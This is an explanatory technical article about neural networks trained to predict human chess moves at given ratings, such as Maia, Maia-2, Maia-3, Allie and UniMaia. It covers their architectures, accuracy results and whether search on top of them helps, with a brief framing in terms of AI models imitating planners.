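# Chess models trained to predict human moves, and what they show about imitating planners

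## Chess players, chess engines and what it means to imitate them

Most chess programs look for the move most likely to win. Since 2020, researchers have also built neural networks that predict the move a human played in a real game, given the position and the players' strength. The best-known families are Allie and Maia, whose later versions are Maia-2 and Maia-3. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced the original Maia.

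Human chess players are planners, at least in part, because they consider what could follow a move before they make it. A network trained to predict their moves therefore imitates planners, and researchers can check its predictions against millions of recorded decisions. The question is whether imitating a planner accurately requires the network to search through future moves as well and, if so, where that search takes place. The answer matters to people who study AI risk because language models also learn from records of what people with goals wrote and did. A model that imitates goal-directed agents might become goal-directed itself, or it might reproduce their behaviour by some other means.

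### Ratings

A rating is a number for playing strength that a federation or website estimates from a player's results. Ratings predict scores, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. In the usual form of the Elo system, named after its inventor Arpad Elo, a player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The Elo formula gives equally rated players an expected score of 0.5 each. A rating lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, and a lead of 200 raises it to 0.76. At 400 points it is 10/11, or about 0.91, so the stronger player is expected to score ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Draws count as half a point, so a player could score 0.91 with 82 wins, 18 draws and no losses in a hundred games.

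The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table based on a slightly different curve, which gives expected scores of 0.92 and 0.08 for gaps between 392 and 411 points. Favourites do a little worse in real games. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, analysed 1.54 million FIDE-rated games and found that the higher-rated player scored 88.2% when the gap was exactly 400 points. That is closer to seven or eight to one, so "about ten to one" is a fair rule of thumb but not an exact figure.

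Differences in chess ratings are meaningful only within one pool of players. Lichess, the free website whose games supply most of the data for human-move prediction, uses a rating system called Glicko-2 and starts every newcomer at 1500. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg collected their data, the mean rating on the site was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. FIDE rates a different population and publishes no rating below 1400. Its standard games give each player at least 60 to 120 minutes, depending on the players' ratings, whereas most of the predictors' training data comes from blitz, in which each player has roughly three to eight minutes. Lichess says on its *Chess rating systems* page that its ratings are often higher than FIDE's and that the two can't be converted directly. The human-move predictors take their skill levels from Lichess, so a model "at 1500" imitates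 a middling Lichess player, not a player with a FIDE rating of 1500.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that plays chess. Most of the networks discussed here are based on the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its neural network takes in a position and returns a policy and a value estimate. The policy gives each possible move a probability. The value estimate is the expected result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

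Suppose White's queen can capture an undefended pawn on the far side of the board. The capture looks natural, but Black has a reply that traps the queen. Castling is the sensible alternative. If the policy gives 60% to the capture, 30% to castling and 10% to everything else (the numbers are invented), an engine that plays the most probable move takes the pawn and loses the queen.

AlphaZero instead runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) before each move, building a tree of future positions through repeated passes called rollouts. Each rollout starts at the current position and moves down the tree, choosing moves by a formula that balances high probability under the policy, good average value so far and few earlier visits. When the rollout reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move along the path.

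In the example, the first rollout tries the capture, and the network evaluates the resulting position, with White a pawn up, at +0.30. The second goes one move deeper, through a harmless reply, and returns +0.25. The third goes through the reply that traps the queen and returns −0.60, which lowers the capture's average to about −0.02. A rollout through castling returns +0.10. Because the search chooses Black's moves to favor Black, later rollouts through the capture keep running into the trap, its average falls further, and the visits shift to castling. When the rollouts run out, the engine plays the move with the most visits. The search has corrected the network's first evaluation of the capture using only the same network's evaluations of later positions.

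Stockfish, for many years the strongest engine, instead uses alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side plays its best reply and skips branches that cannot affect the result. MCTS averages over the positions it has visited. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel, whereas a search for the single best line carries the largest error to the top of the search tree. In their comparison, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, and AlphaZero won their 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Stockfish has since added a neural network to evaluate positions but has kept its alpha-beta search, as *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) recounts.

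Both are forms of explicit search, a separate procedure that tries out future moves when the engine picks a move. In search-free play, the engine skips this procedure and chooses from the policy alone. Such play need not be weak. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the best networks that play with almost no search reach up to human master strength.

### Training to win and training to predict

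AlphaZero's network begins with random play and improves by playing against itself. For every position in these games, training compares the network's outputs with two targets. One is the final result z. The other is π, the share of visits that each move received in a search of 800 rollouts. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where v is the value estimate, p is the policy, θ stands for the network's parameters, and the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term is smallest when p equals π. The network thus learns to propose immediately what the search needed 800 rollouts to find, so in the example the policy would move its weight from the capture to castling. The next search then starts from better proposals and produces better targets. Winning enters through z: results train the value estimate, the value estimate steers the search,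 and the search trains the policy. AlphaZero's chess training went around this loop for 44 million games.

Maia keeps the network's design but trains it on human games instead of self-play. The target for the policy is the single move h that the human made, and the policy's loss for the position is −log p(h).

Suppose a player rated 1100 takes a pawn and loses the queen, when castling was the better move. A network that gave castling 70% and the capture 20% incurs a loss of 1.61, using natural logarithms. A network with those two figures reversed incurs only 0.36. The first network has the higher loss even though it gave the better move more probability, because the loss depends only on the probability assigned to the move played, regardless of its quality. Over many similar positions, the network with the lowest average loss is the one whose probabilities equal the frequencies of the players'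 choices. If 60% of players at this level take the pawn, the ideal policy gives the capture 60%.

Maia's value estimate also predicts who will win a game between the human players it imitates, which can differ from who would win between two strong engines. A position that is lost against perfect play may still offer good winning chances in a game between players rated 1100.

AlphaZero's policy and Maia's both copy a planner. AlphaZero's copies a search that grows stronger as the network does, while Maia's copies a group of people whose strength stays the same. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained the same architecture on both kinds of target, using human moves for Maia-3 and moves chosen by search for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. When the network trained on search moves played without any search, it outperformed earlier search-free chess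 networks. A network can therefore imitate at least one planner, a mechanical one, to a high standard in a single pass. Whether a network can imitate human planners as well is a separate question.

### Three places where search can be

The people whose moves make up the training data may search before they move. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes how a player generates candidate moves, imagines each one along with the opponent's replies and the answers to those, evaluates the resulting positions, and decides. It is less clear how much of this players do in quick online games. The best large-scale evidence comes from Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. They used Stockfish to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in each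 position, and compared this benefit with how long players took to move in over 12 million Lichess games. Players thought longer where deeper search helped more, and the relationship was stronger among stronger players. Thinking time is indirect evidence of search, but this pattern would be odd if people were just playing the first move that came to mind.

According to research reviewed in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, experts rely mostly on pattern recognition when the position is simple or time is short, as it always is in blitz. Human game data therefore probably mix moves chosen by pattern recognition with moves chosen by calculation. A network can match a human by predicting an obvious recapture without imitating much planning, so positions where the human had to calculate are a better test of whether it imitates planning.

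Search can also be explicit, run by separate code outside the network. This kind is the easiest to study because researchers can remove it or change the number of rollouts and measure the effect. Maia predicts moves without explicit search, while Allie has versions with and without it.

Search can also happen inside the network's computation. A network passes a position through a series of layers. Training could in principle lead some layers to represent a promising move and its likely reply, and others to use that information to choose the present move. A network with this kind of learned look-ahead would still count as search-free, because that term describes only what happens outside the network. Monroe and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of learned planning in one of Leela's networks. However, Leela's networks learn from moves chosen by MCTS, so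 the finding may not apply to a network trained on amateur blitz games.

### Three measures of success

Whether imitation needs search also depends on what counts as imitating well. The standard measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the human played. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* points out that the same person may choose different moves when they meet the same position twice, so accuracy is unlikely to approach 100%. A model also can't score well by memory alone, because most positions in real games occur only once. After four moves by each side, there are already hundreds of billions of possibilities.

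A second measure is skill calibration, which is how closely the model's playing strength matches the rating it is meant to imitate. A model can do well on this measure and still match human moves poorly. Chess websites have long offered weaker opponents by limiting how deep an engine can search, and with the right limit such an engine wins and loses about as often as an amateur. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 versions of Stockfish limited in this way and found that the engines matched human moves only 33 to 41% of the time. Every version, even the most restricted, matched players rated 1900 better than players rated 1100, so the limit made Stockfish weaker without making it play like weak humans. A model can also match nearly all human moves and still play at the wrong strength, because a few decisive moves can settle a game.

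A model can also match humans in process, meaning that it arrives at its moves in something like the way the human did. Neither accuracy nor strength can establish this, because calculation and recognition often lead to the same move. Researchers have to examine the network's internal computation, or interfere with it and watch how the output changes. Even then, they have to interpret the results carefully, because a network can contain look-ahead and still play a move that the look-ahead did not select. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports a chess network in which learned priors, the network's ingrained preferences among moves, override its look-ahead.

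## How networks learn to predict the move of a player with a given rating

Players of different strength choose different moves in the same position, so a predictor needs the player's rating as well as the board. The original Maia has a separate network for each range of ratings, while Maia-2 and Maia-3 use one network for all ratings and take the rating as an input. On a common test, the share of human moves predicted correctly rose from about 52% with the original Maia to 57% with Maia-3. None of the three runs an explicit search.

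### Maia: one network for each rating range

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into ranges 100 rating points wide and kept only those in which both players were in the same range. They trained a separate network on 12 million games from each of the nine ranges that start at 1100, 1200 and so on up to 1900. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play on the same number of games.

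Each Maia network takes in the current position and the 12 plies before it, where a ply is one move by one player. The networks are small, and a much larger version was only slightly more accurate. Adding tree search lowered accuracy, so Maia doesn't use it.

The test games came from December 2019, a month not included in the training data. For each rating range, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg drew 10,000 games, which yielded about 500,000 positions. They removed the first 10 plies of every game because many players open from memory. They also removed every move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, because players short of time sometimes move almost at random, and left out games that gave each player a minute or less. Later researchers used similar filters, so most of the accuracies below describe moves made after the opening by players with some time on the clock.

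Engines built to win predict human moves poorly on these test sets. Among the depth-limited versions of Stockfish, the strongest were the best predictors at almost every rating level, even for weak players. Accuracy does not rise steadily with depth. At the rating level where each version was most accurate, Stockfish matched 39.1% of moves when limited to 1 ply, 35.4% at 5 plies and 41.1% at 15 plies. The versions limited to 11, 13 and 15 plies had almost the same accuracy, although they differ considerably in strength.

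McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that Stockfish and humans get stronger in largely unrelated ways. A plausible reason is that a depth limit stops Stockfish from calculating beyond a fixed number of moves but leaves its calculation within that limit exact. Weak players, by contrast, may overlook a capture one move away and still follow a familiar plan for several moves.

Another way to weaken an engine is to stop its self-play training early. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight snapshots of Leela from different stages of training. The best matched 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish, but each snapshot's accuracy hardly changed with the players' ratings. One snapshot of middling strength matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The mistakes a half-trained Leela makes aren't typical of any particular human level.

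The Maia networks are more accurate, and each is at its best near the rating it was trained on:

| Network | Test range where accuracy peaks | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each network's accuracy falls on both sides of its peak. The lowest accuracy within the nine ranges is 46%, when the 1900 network predicts players rated 1100, and this equals the best result of any engine at any level. Most networks peak slightly above the ratings they were trained on, probably because stronger players' moves are generally easier to predict.

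The networks are also more alike than their peaks suggest. Neighbouring networks in the table predict the same move in 77 to 79% of positions, and the 1100 and 1900 networks still agree in 65%, despite the 800-point difference in rating.

Maia predicts human moves better than Leela whether or not the best move is obvious. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg grouped positions by how much better the best move was than the second best, a rough measure of how obvious the choice was. All models did better when this gap was large, but Maia's lead stayed about the same across groups. The researchers also grouped positions by the quality of the move the human played. Bad moves were harder to predict for both Maia and the engines, but the Maia networks were almost always ahead of Leela, even on blunders.

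A network trained specifically to predict blunders did so far better than networks trained to predict moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, their network was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone, and 71.7% when it was also given the ratings, the clocks and an engine's evaluation. Human errors are thus partly predictable from the position, but a network that ranks individual moves well is not necessarily good at estimating the overall risk of an error.

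### Maia-2: one network for all ratings

Networks trained separately for each rating level can make predictions that change erratically from one level to the next. In one puzzle with a checkmate in one move, the 1100 network predicted the mating move and the 1700 network did not. Players rarely get worse at something so basic as they improve, and a training tool that predicted they would would be of little use. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a single network for all ratings.

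Maia-2 takes in the current position, the rating of the player to move and the rating of the opponent. It sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above (*Playing Dumb*, 2026). Each category has an embedding, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts. The embeddings let the network treat players in different categories differently while sharing the rest of its parameters across all categories.

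Tang and colleagues' model uses the rating in a step they call skill-aware attention. Before this step, a convolutional network, which detects the same local patterns anywhere on the board, turns the position into a set of feature maps. Each map is an 8-by-8 grid of numbers that represents some aspect of the position. The maps do not depend on the players' ratings.

The maps then go through attention, an operation that lets a network combine pieces of information in varying proportions. For each map, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one map's query and another map's key determines how much of the other map's value to mix in. Maia-2 shifts every query by an amount that depends on the two ratings:

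Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W*

output = softmax(Q*Kᵀ/√d)V

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The vectors e_a and e_o are the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ means joining them end to end, and W* is a learned matrix. The softmax function turns the match scores between queries and keys into weights that add to 1.

In the earlier position, White's queen can capture a pawn but would then be trapped. In a simplified picture, one feature map marks pieces White can capture and another marks squares where a white piece could be trapped. A low rating might shift the queries towards the map of captures, and a high rating towards the map of traps. The network would then predict the capture for the weak player and castling for the strong one, from the same description of the board. Real feature maps seldom have such clear meanings. But the final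 part of Maia-2, which scores the moves, is the same for all ratings, as *Playing Dumb* points out, so any difference between the predictions must arise earlier.

The network also learns from extra targets, such as which moves are legal, which piece the human moved and whether the move gave check. To see what each part of the design contributes, Tang and colleagues trained versions of Maia-2 on the original Maia's source data. The full design had an average accuracy of 52.7%. Accuracy fell to 52.1% without the extra targets, and to 51.8% when skill-aware attention was replaced by appending the ratings to the position features.

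The main version of Maia-2 learned from 169 million games, with extra weight on games between players of unequal strength, which the original Maia had left out. The games were rapid, a category that allows 8 to 15 minutes per player and is slower than blitz. Lichess rates the two categories separately, and a rapid rating of 1800 indicates a weaker player than a blitz rating of 1800. CSSLab, the University of Toronto group that leads the project, offers one network for each category on its *Maia-2* page.

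Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2 has an average accuracy of 53.3% across three rating groups, almost two points above the best original Maia network. This comparison somewhat overstates Maia-2's advantage because it uses the same original network for all three groups, whereas someone using the original Maia would pick the network closest to the player's rating. Using the best original network for each group gives an average of 52.4% and reduces the lead to about 0.8 points. Most of that lead comes from players rated between 1600 and 2000.

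Maia-2's improvement over the original networks is clearer in the probabilities it assigns to moves. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. Maia-2's perplexity is 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best original network. Accuracy misses much of this gain because it depends only on which move a network ranks first.

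Tang and colleagues used two tests to check whether the predictions are consistent across ratings. They call the predictions for a position monotonic if the probability of the correct move, as judged by Stockfish, rises at every step up in rating, and transitional if the most probable move is wrong up to some rating and correct at every rating above it. Maia-2's predictions were monotonic for 27% of positions and transitional for about 22%, compared with 1% and 17% for the original networks. In the checkmate puzzle, Maia-2's probability for the winning move rose from 0.22 at 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the winning move became the most probable at 1500.

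The gap on the monotonic test is so large partly because the test is very strict. A position fails if the prediction reverses even slightly between two neighbouring ratings, and nine separately trained networks will produce such reversals by chance. The gap is much narrower on the transitional test, which ignores small fluctuations. Neither test compares the predictions with how often players at each rating find the move, so they measure how smoothly the predictions change with rating, not whether Maia-2 is right about how people improve.

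With a single network, researchers can also change one player's rating and keep everything else fixed. Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's prediction in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. The opponent's rating therefore has a small effect on the predicted move, though players may well take more risks against weaker opponents.

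Tang and colleagues also examined how the rating affects the network's internal numbers. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to recover a given fact from those numbers. After the skill-aware attention, a probe recovered Stockfish's evaluation of the position better at high ratings than at low ones. Probes generally recovered such concepts less well after that step than before it, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be an adjustment for human imperfection. If so, the network imitates weak players partly by computing an accurate picture of the position and then discarding some of it. However, a probe can only show that information is present, not that the network uses it to choose a move.

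### Maia-3: squares, geometry and a blended rating

Maia-3 uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which passes information between tokens using attention. The tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of pieces of text, so attention can carry information directly from a rook's square to the square of the piece it attacks. Monroe and colleagues argue that using squares as tokens suits chess better than using Maia-2's feature maps, each of which covers the whole board.

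For each square in the current position and the seven positions before it, the network receives 12 numbers that indicate which of the 12 kinds of piece, if any, stands there. The input for each square also includes both players' ratings. The network scores each move as a pair of squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands.

Attention alone doesn't account for where tokens are, so designers have to add information about position. Language models usually treat nearby words as more relevant than distant ones, but on a chessboard, the relevance of one square to another also depends on the pieces. For example, a1 and h8 are opposite corners, but a bishop on one can reach the other in a single move if nothing blocks the diagonal.

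Maia-3 uses Geometric Attention Bias, which lets the pattern of connections between squares change with the position. The network compresses the whole board into a short summary and uses it to blend a set of learned templates. Each template is a table that gives, for every pair of squares, how strongly one should draw on information from the other. The network adds the blended table to the ordinary attention scores, which depend on the contents of the squares.

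In an example from Monroe and colleagues, a white rook is on c1 and a black knight is on c5. The ordinary scores for the rook's square are high for important pieces anywhere on the board, and the geometric scores are high for squares a rook's move away. The knight stands out when the two are added because it is an important piece on one of those squares. In another of their networks, trained on Leela's games, one set of geometric scores covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves near the end, when the king becomes an active piece.

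In tests with a network of 5 million parameters, Geometric Attention Bias gave an accuracy of 55.4%, compared with 54.7% and 54.6% for two simpler ways of encoding position. This gain is modest, but with the geometric method a network of 3 million parameters reached 54.8%, about the same as the simpler methods reached with 5 million.

Maia-3 does not sort ratings into categories. It uses a method that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, introduced for Allie, a transformer that represents a game as a sequence of moves. They could have given each rating its own embedding, but few games would have been available for any one rating, and nothing would have told the network that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Allie instead learns one embedding for a weak player and one for a strong player, and blends them. Maia-3 places the weak embedding at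 a rating of 0 and the strong one at 5000. The embedding for a rating k is

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

For a player rated 1500, γ is (5000 − 1500)/5000, or 0.7, so the embedding is 70% weak and 30% strong. If an entry is 1 in the weak embedding and −1 in the strong one, its value at 1500 is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 1600, γ is 0.68 and the entry is 0.36. Every game in the training data adjusts the same two embeddings, whatever the players' ratings. No human is rated 0 or 5000; these are only the ends of the scale, and real players fall in the middle. Allie's scale runs from 500 to 3000, so its embedding for a player rated 1500 is 60% weak and 40% strong.

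Tang and colleagues chose rating categories for Maia-2 because play does not change linearly with rating. The blend does change linearly, but the network's later layers can respond to it nonlinearly, so a small change in rating can still switch the predicted move. According to Monroe and colleagues, the network could represent just as much if it received the rating as a plain number. The blend's practical advantage over Maia-2 is at high ratings, because Maia-2 puts players rated 2050 and 2800 in the same category.

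Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled to give every skill level about equal weight. They released it in three sizes, and CSSLab's *Maia-3* page explains how to run them as chess engines, with separate settings for the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the temperature.

The comparison with earlier models uses the test set that Zhang and colleagues built for Allie. It contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, selected with filters similar to those used for the original Maia. Each 100-point rating range has roughly the same number of games. "History" in the table means that a model is given earlier moves or positions as well as the current position.

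| Model | Accuracy | Parameters | History | Explicit search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million | yes | no |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million | yes | no |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million | yes | no |
| Allie with adaptive search | 55.9% | 355 million | yes | yes |
| Allie, policy only | 55.7% | 355 million | yes | no |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | yes | no |
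| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | no | no |
| Original Maia | 51.6% | 92 million | listed as no | no |

The margin of error is 0.1 points, so chance does not explain the large Maia-3's lead over Allie, even when Allie uses search. The small Maia-3 comes within half a point of Allie with about a seventieth of the parameters. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a separate chess system built on Maia-3, calls Maia-3 the most accurate human move predictor. Johnson's *ChessMimic* (2026) tested the released networks on 849,730 positions reconstructed from the same games and reported accuracies of 57.3% for the large Maia-3 and 52.2% for Maia-2, very close to the published figures.

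The lower rows of the table are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tested the original Maia using whichever of its nine networks was closest to the player's rating, but those networks stop at 1900 and the test set includes many stronger players. The table also lists the original Maia as using no history, although McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe a network that takes in the previous 12 plies. If the test supplied only the current position, 51.6% understates how well the original Maia can predict moves.

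GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI that was not designed for chess, did better than both older Maias. It received each game as text, so it had the full sequence of moves.

### What earlier moves add

Tang and colleagues left the history of the game out of Maia-2's input, partly because the best move in chess doesn't depend on how the position arose, apart from a few rules about castling, en passant captures and repeated positions. They also cited faster training and the freedom to use positions that don't come from real games. They expected the history to have little, if any, effect on the moves people play.

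Networks predict human moves more accurately when they see the moves that led to the position. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that 12 plies of history (six moves by each player) raised the original Maia's accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Monroe and colleagues trained the small Maia-3 with different amounts of history and found that its accuracy was 54.0% with none and 55.4% with either seven or 31 earlier positions. The last three or four moves by each player evidently carry nearly all the useful information. The benefit was greatest for weak players and shrank steadily as ratings rose.

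Monroe and colleagues suggest that move history helps because it gives information about the player. Someone who has just used two moves to bring a knight towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack, even when the position calls for something else. A model imitating a planner can therefore use earlier moves as evidence of a plan in progress, and guess the next step without working out the plan from the current position. History helps partly because it lets the model observe the results of the player's planning, which is easier than reproducing that planning.

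The figures also roughly show where Maia-3's advantage comes from. The small version without history scores 54.0%, two points more than Maia-2, with less than a quarter of its parameters. History adds 1.4 points, and growing the network from 5 to 79 million parameters adds 1.7. The initial two points reflect the combined effect of the new architecture, newer data, a finer treatment of ratings and training on games from the same time control as the test, and these experiments can't separate them.

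### One model per rating again, and accuracy by rating

Johnson's own system, ChessMimic, returns to the original Maia's use of a separate network for each rating range. It has 14 move-prediction networks of about 9 million parameters each, from one for players below 1000 to one for players at 2200 and above. Each network takes in the position, the last 12 plies, the player's exact rating and the time left on the player's clock. Johnson trained only the network for the 1800s from scratch and adapted the others from it with brief further training, so they share a starting point, unlike the original Maia networks.

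ChessMimic also replaces the usual logarithmic loss, which Maia uses, with the Brier score. This is the sum over all legal moves of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the move played and 0 for the rest). Johnson chose it because the same player may choose different moves in the same position. The logarithmic loss is equally suitable for this, since both losses are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. In practice, the Brier score limits the penalty when a player makes a move to which the network gave a probability near zero, whereas the logarithmic loss can grow without limit.

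Johnson tested the networks on 4.8 million positions from blitz games played in April 2026, taking one random position from each game so that no game counted more than once. ChessMimic matched 56.2% of the moves and Maia-2's blitz version matched 52.6%. The breakdown by rating, of which these are selected rows, includes Maia-3:

| Rating of player to move | Maia-2 | Maia-3, small | Maia-3, large | ChessMimic |
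|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1000 | 47.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% | 51.1% |
| 1100–1200 | 50.9% | 53.3% | 54.4% | 54.0% |
| 1500–1600 | 52.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% | 55.9% |
| 1900–2000 | 54.4% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 58.3% |
| 2200 and above | 53.7% | 59.2% | 61.9% | 59.8% |

ChessMimic's accuracy falls between that of the small and medium versions of Maia-3 in all 14 rating ranges, about where its size would put it. Using a separate network for each range therefore makes little difference to accuracy. It does take more storage than using a single network, since ChessMimic's 14 networks have about 132 million parameters in total.

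Stronger players are easier to predict. The large version of Maia-3 correctly predicts 51.4% of moves by players rated below 1000 and 61.9% by players rated 2200 or above. Maia-2 is the exception, as its accuracy levels off around 1900 and then falls slightly. This is probably partly because it groups everyone above 2000 into one category, but its data and architecture also differ from the other networks'. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3's accuracy drops too, but only above about 2600.

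Network size also matters more for strong players. Going from the small to the large Maia-3 adds 0.9 points for players rated below 1000 and 2.7 points for those rated 2200 and above. Monroe and colleagues found the same pattern and attribute it to the kind of mistakes players make. They argue that weak play is simple but inconsistent, so a bigger network has little left to learn, while strong play is consistent but sophisticated. The larger gain for strong players would make equal sense if predicting them required the network to reproduce more of their calculation or if they simply recognised more patterns.

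Tactical puzzles come closer to testing calculation, since each has one correct move, which often works only because of what follows. Johnson gave ChessMimic 74,424 puzzles from Lichess. The network for players below 1000 found the correct move in 52.6% of them, and the network for players at 2200 and above in 76.5%. One of the steepest rises, from 29.7% to 63.2%, was in puzzles solved by an in-between move, which is played before a capture or recapture that seems urgent. Even the strongest network found only 43.2% of the sacrifices, in which a player gives up a piece for a later gain. A network trained only on human moves can thus handle, without search, many positions where a person would have to calculate, but it does worst where the reward comes late.

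The networks also learned from the game records that people play worse in a hurry. Johnson took a sample of positions and changed the clock input from 120 seconds left to one. The most probable move changed in 16 to 21% of positions, and the average probability of the top move fell from 0.55 to 0.47. The average quality of the moves, weighted by their probabilities, worsened by about a quarter of a pawn.

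### Describing the player in words

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets the user describe the player in ordinary language. A prompt can give the players' ratings, the time control and the opening they should follow. The system's two main parts are a language model that processes the prompt and one of Leela's networks.

Siu and Istead leave Leela's network unchanged and add a second branch that combines the prompt with the network's representation of the board. This branch adds a correction to the network's internal values after each layer, and a final one to the move scores. All the corrections start at zero, so before training the system makes the same predictions as Leela's network. Training on human games then adjusts the corrections and part of the language model.

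On a version of the Allie test that includes opening moves, Leela's network alone matched 41.3% of human moves. UniMaia's corrections raised this to 55.5%, compared with 52.3% for Maia-2 and 56.4% for Allie. UniMaia was trained on only about 67 million moves, under 1% of the number used for Maia-2. This suggests that a network trained to play well already contains most of what is needed to predict human moves.

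UniMaia scored 55.9% against Allie's 53.9% when the test supplied varied written prompts. Part of that lead comes from extra information, because the prompts can include the opening's name and even its moves, which Allie does not receive. Siu and Istead also found that small changes in wording could noticeably change the predicted moves.

When Siu and Istead varied only the rating in UniMaia's prompt, the probabilities of the leading moves changed smoothly in the opening, middlegame and endgame positions they examined. Below the ratings in the training data, the trend partly reversed and UniMaia began to play better again. Siu and Istead attribute this to the unchanged Leela network underneath. The corrections to that network had learned to imitate weak players only at ratings with training examples, so below those ratings the original network's stronger play began to influence UniMaia's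 moves.

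## Running a search on top of a human-move predictor

Chess players calculate before at least some of their moves, so a move predictor might become more accurate if it searched too. Two tests on the original Maia networks gave opposite results. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who created Maia, added a Monte Carlo tree search with 10 rollouts, and accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran 50 rollouts on three of the same networks, and accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different values for a constant that controls how readily the search departs from the human moves the network predicts.

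### How the search divides its rollouts

At every position in its tree, MCTS explores the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c_puct · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the rollouts through move a, and P(a) is the probability the policy gives that move. The search has tried the move n(a) times from this position, and N is the total for all moves. The second term is a bonus for moves that are probable under the policy, and it shrinks as the search tries them. The researcher chooses the constant c_puct, which sets the size of the bonus.

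Suppose the human-move predictor gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B a probability of 0.3, and their average values in the search are 0.50 and 0.56. After nine rollouts, six through A and three through B, √N is 3. If c_puct is 1, A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 3/7, or 0.76, and B scores 0.56 + 0.3 × 3/4, or 0.79, so the next rollout goes through B. If c_puct is 5, A scores 1.79 and B scores 1.69, so the next rollout goes through A.

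After the last rollout, the program predicts the move with the most visits. A large exploration constant keeps the visits roughly proportional to the policy's probabilities, and a small one lets them concentrate on the move with the highest value.

### A penalty for leaving the human policy

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what this formula achieves overall. Let y(a) be the share of visits that move a receives. As the rollouts accumulate, these shares come close to the ones that maximise

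Σ Q(a) y(a) − λ Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)),

where the sums run over all legal moves and λ is roughly c_puct/√N. The first sum is the average value of the moves, weighted by their visits. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when the visit shares equal the policy. The search thus maximises value minus a penalty for leaving the policy, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

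The selection formula follows from the expression above. If move a's share grows slightly, the expression changes at the rate Q(a) + λP(a)/y(a), plus a term that is the same for every move. Replacing y(a) with n(a)/N and λ with c_puct/√N gives Q(a) + c_puct · P(a) · √N / n(a), which is the selection formula without the 1 added to n(a) to prevent division by zero. Each rollout therefore goes to the move where an extra visit increases the expression most.

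In an ordinary engine, the penalty only helps the search use the policy's move probabilities efficiently. Jacob and colleagues pointed out that when the policy comes from human games, the penalty also keeps the search close to what humans play. The penalty weakens as the search gets longer, so with the same constant, a search of 50 rollouts departs further from the human policy than one of 10.

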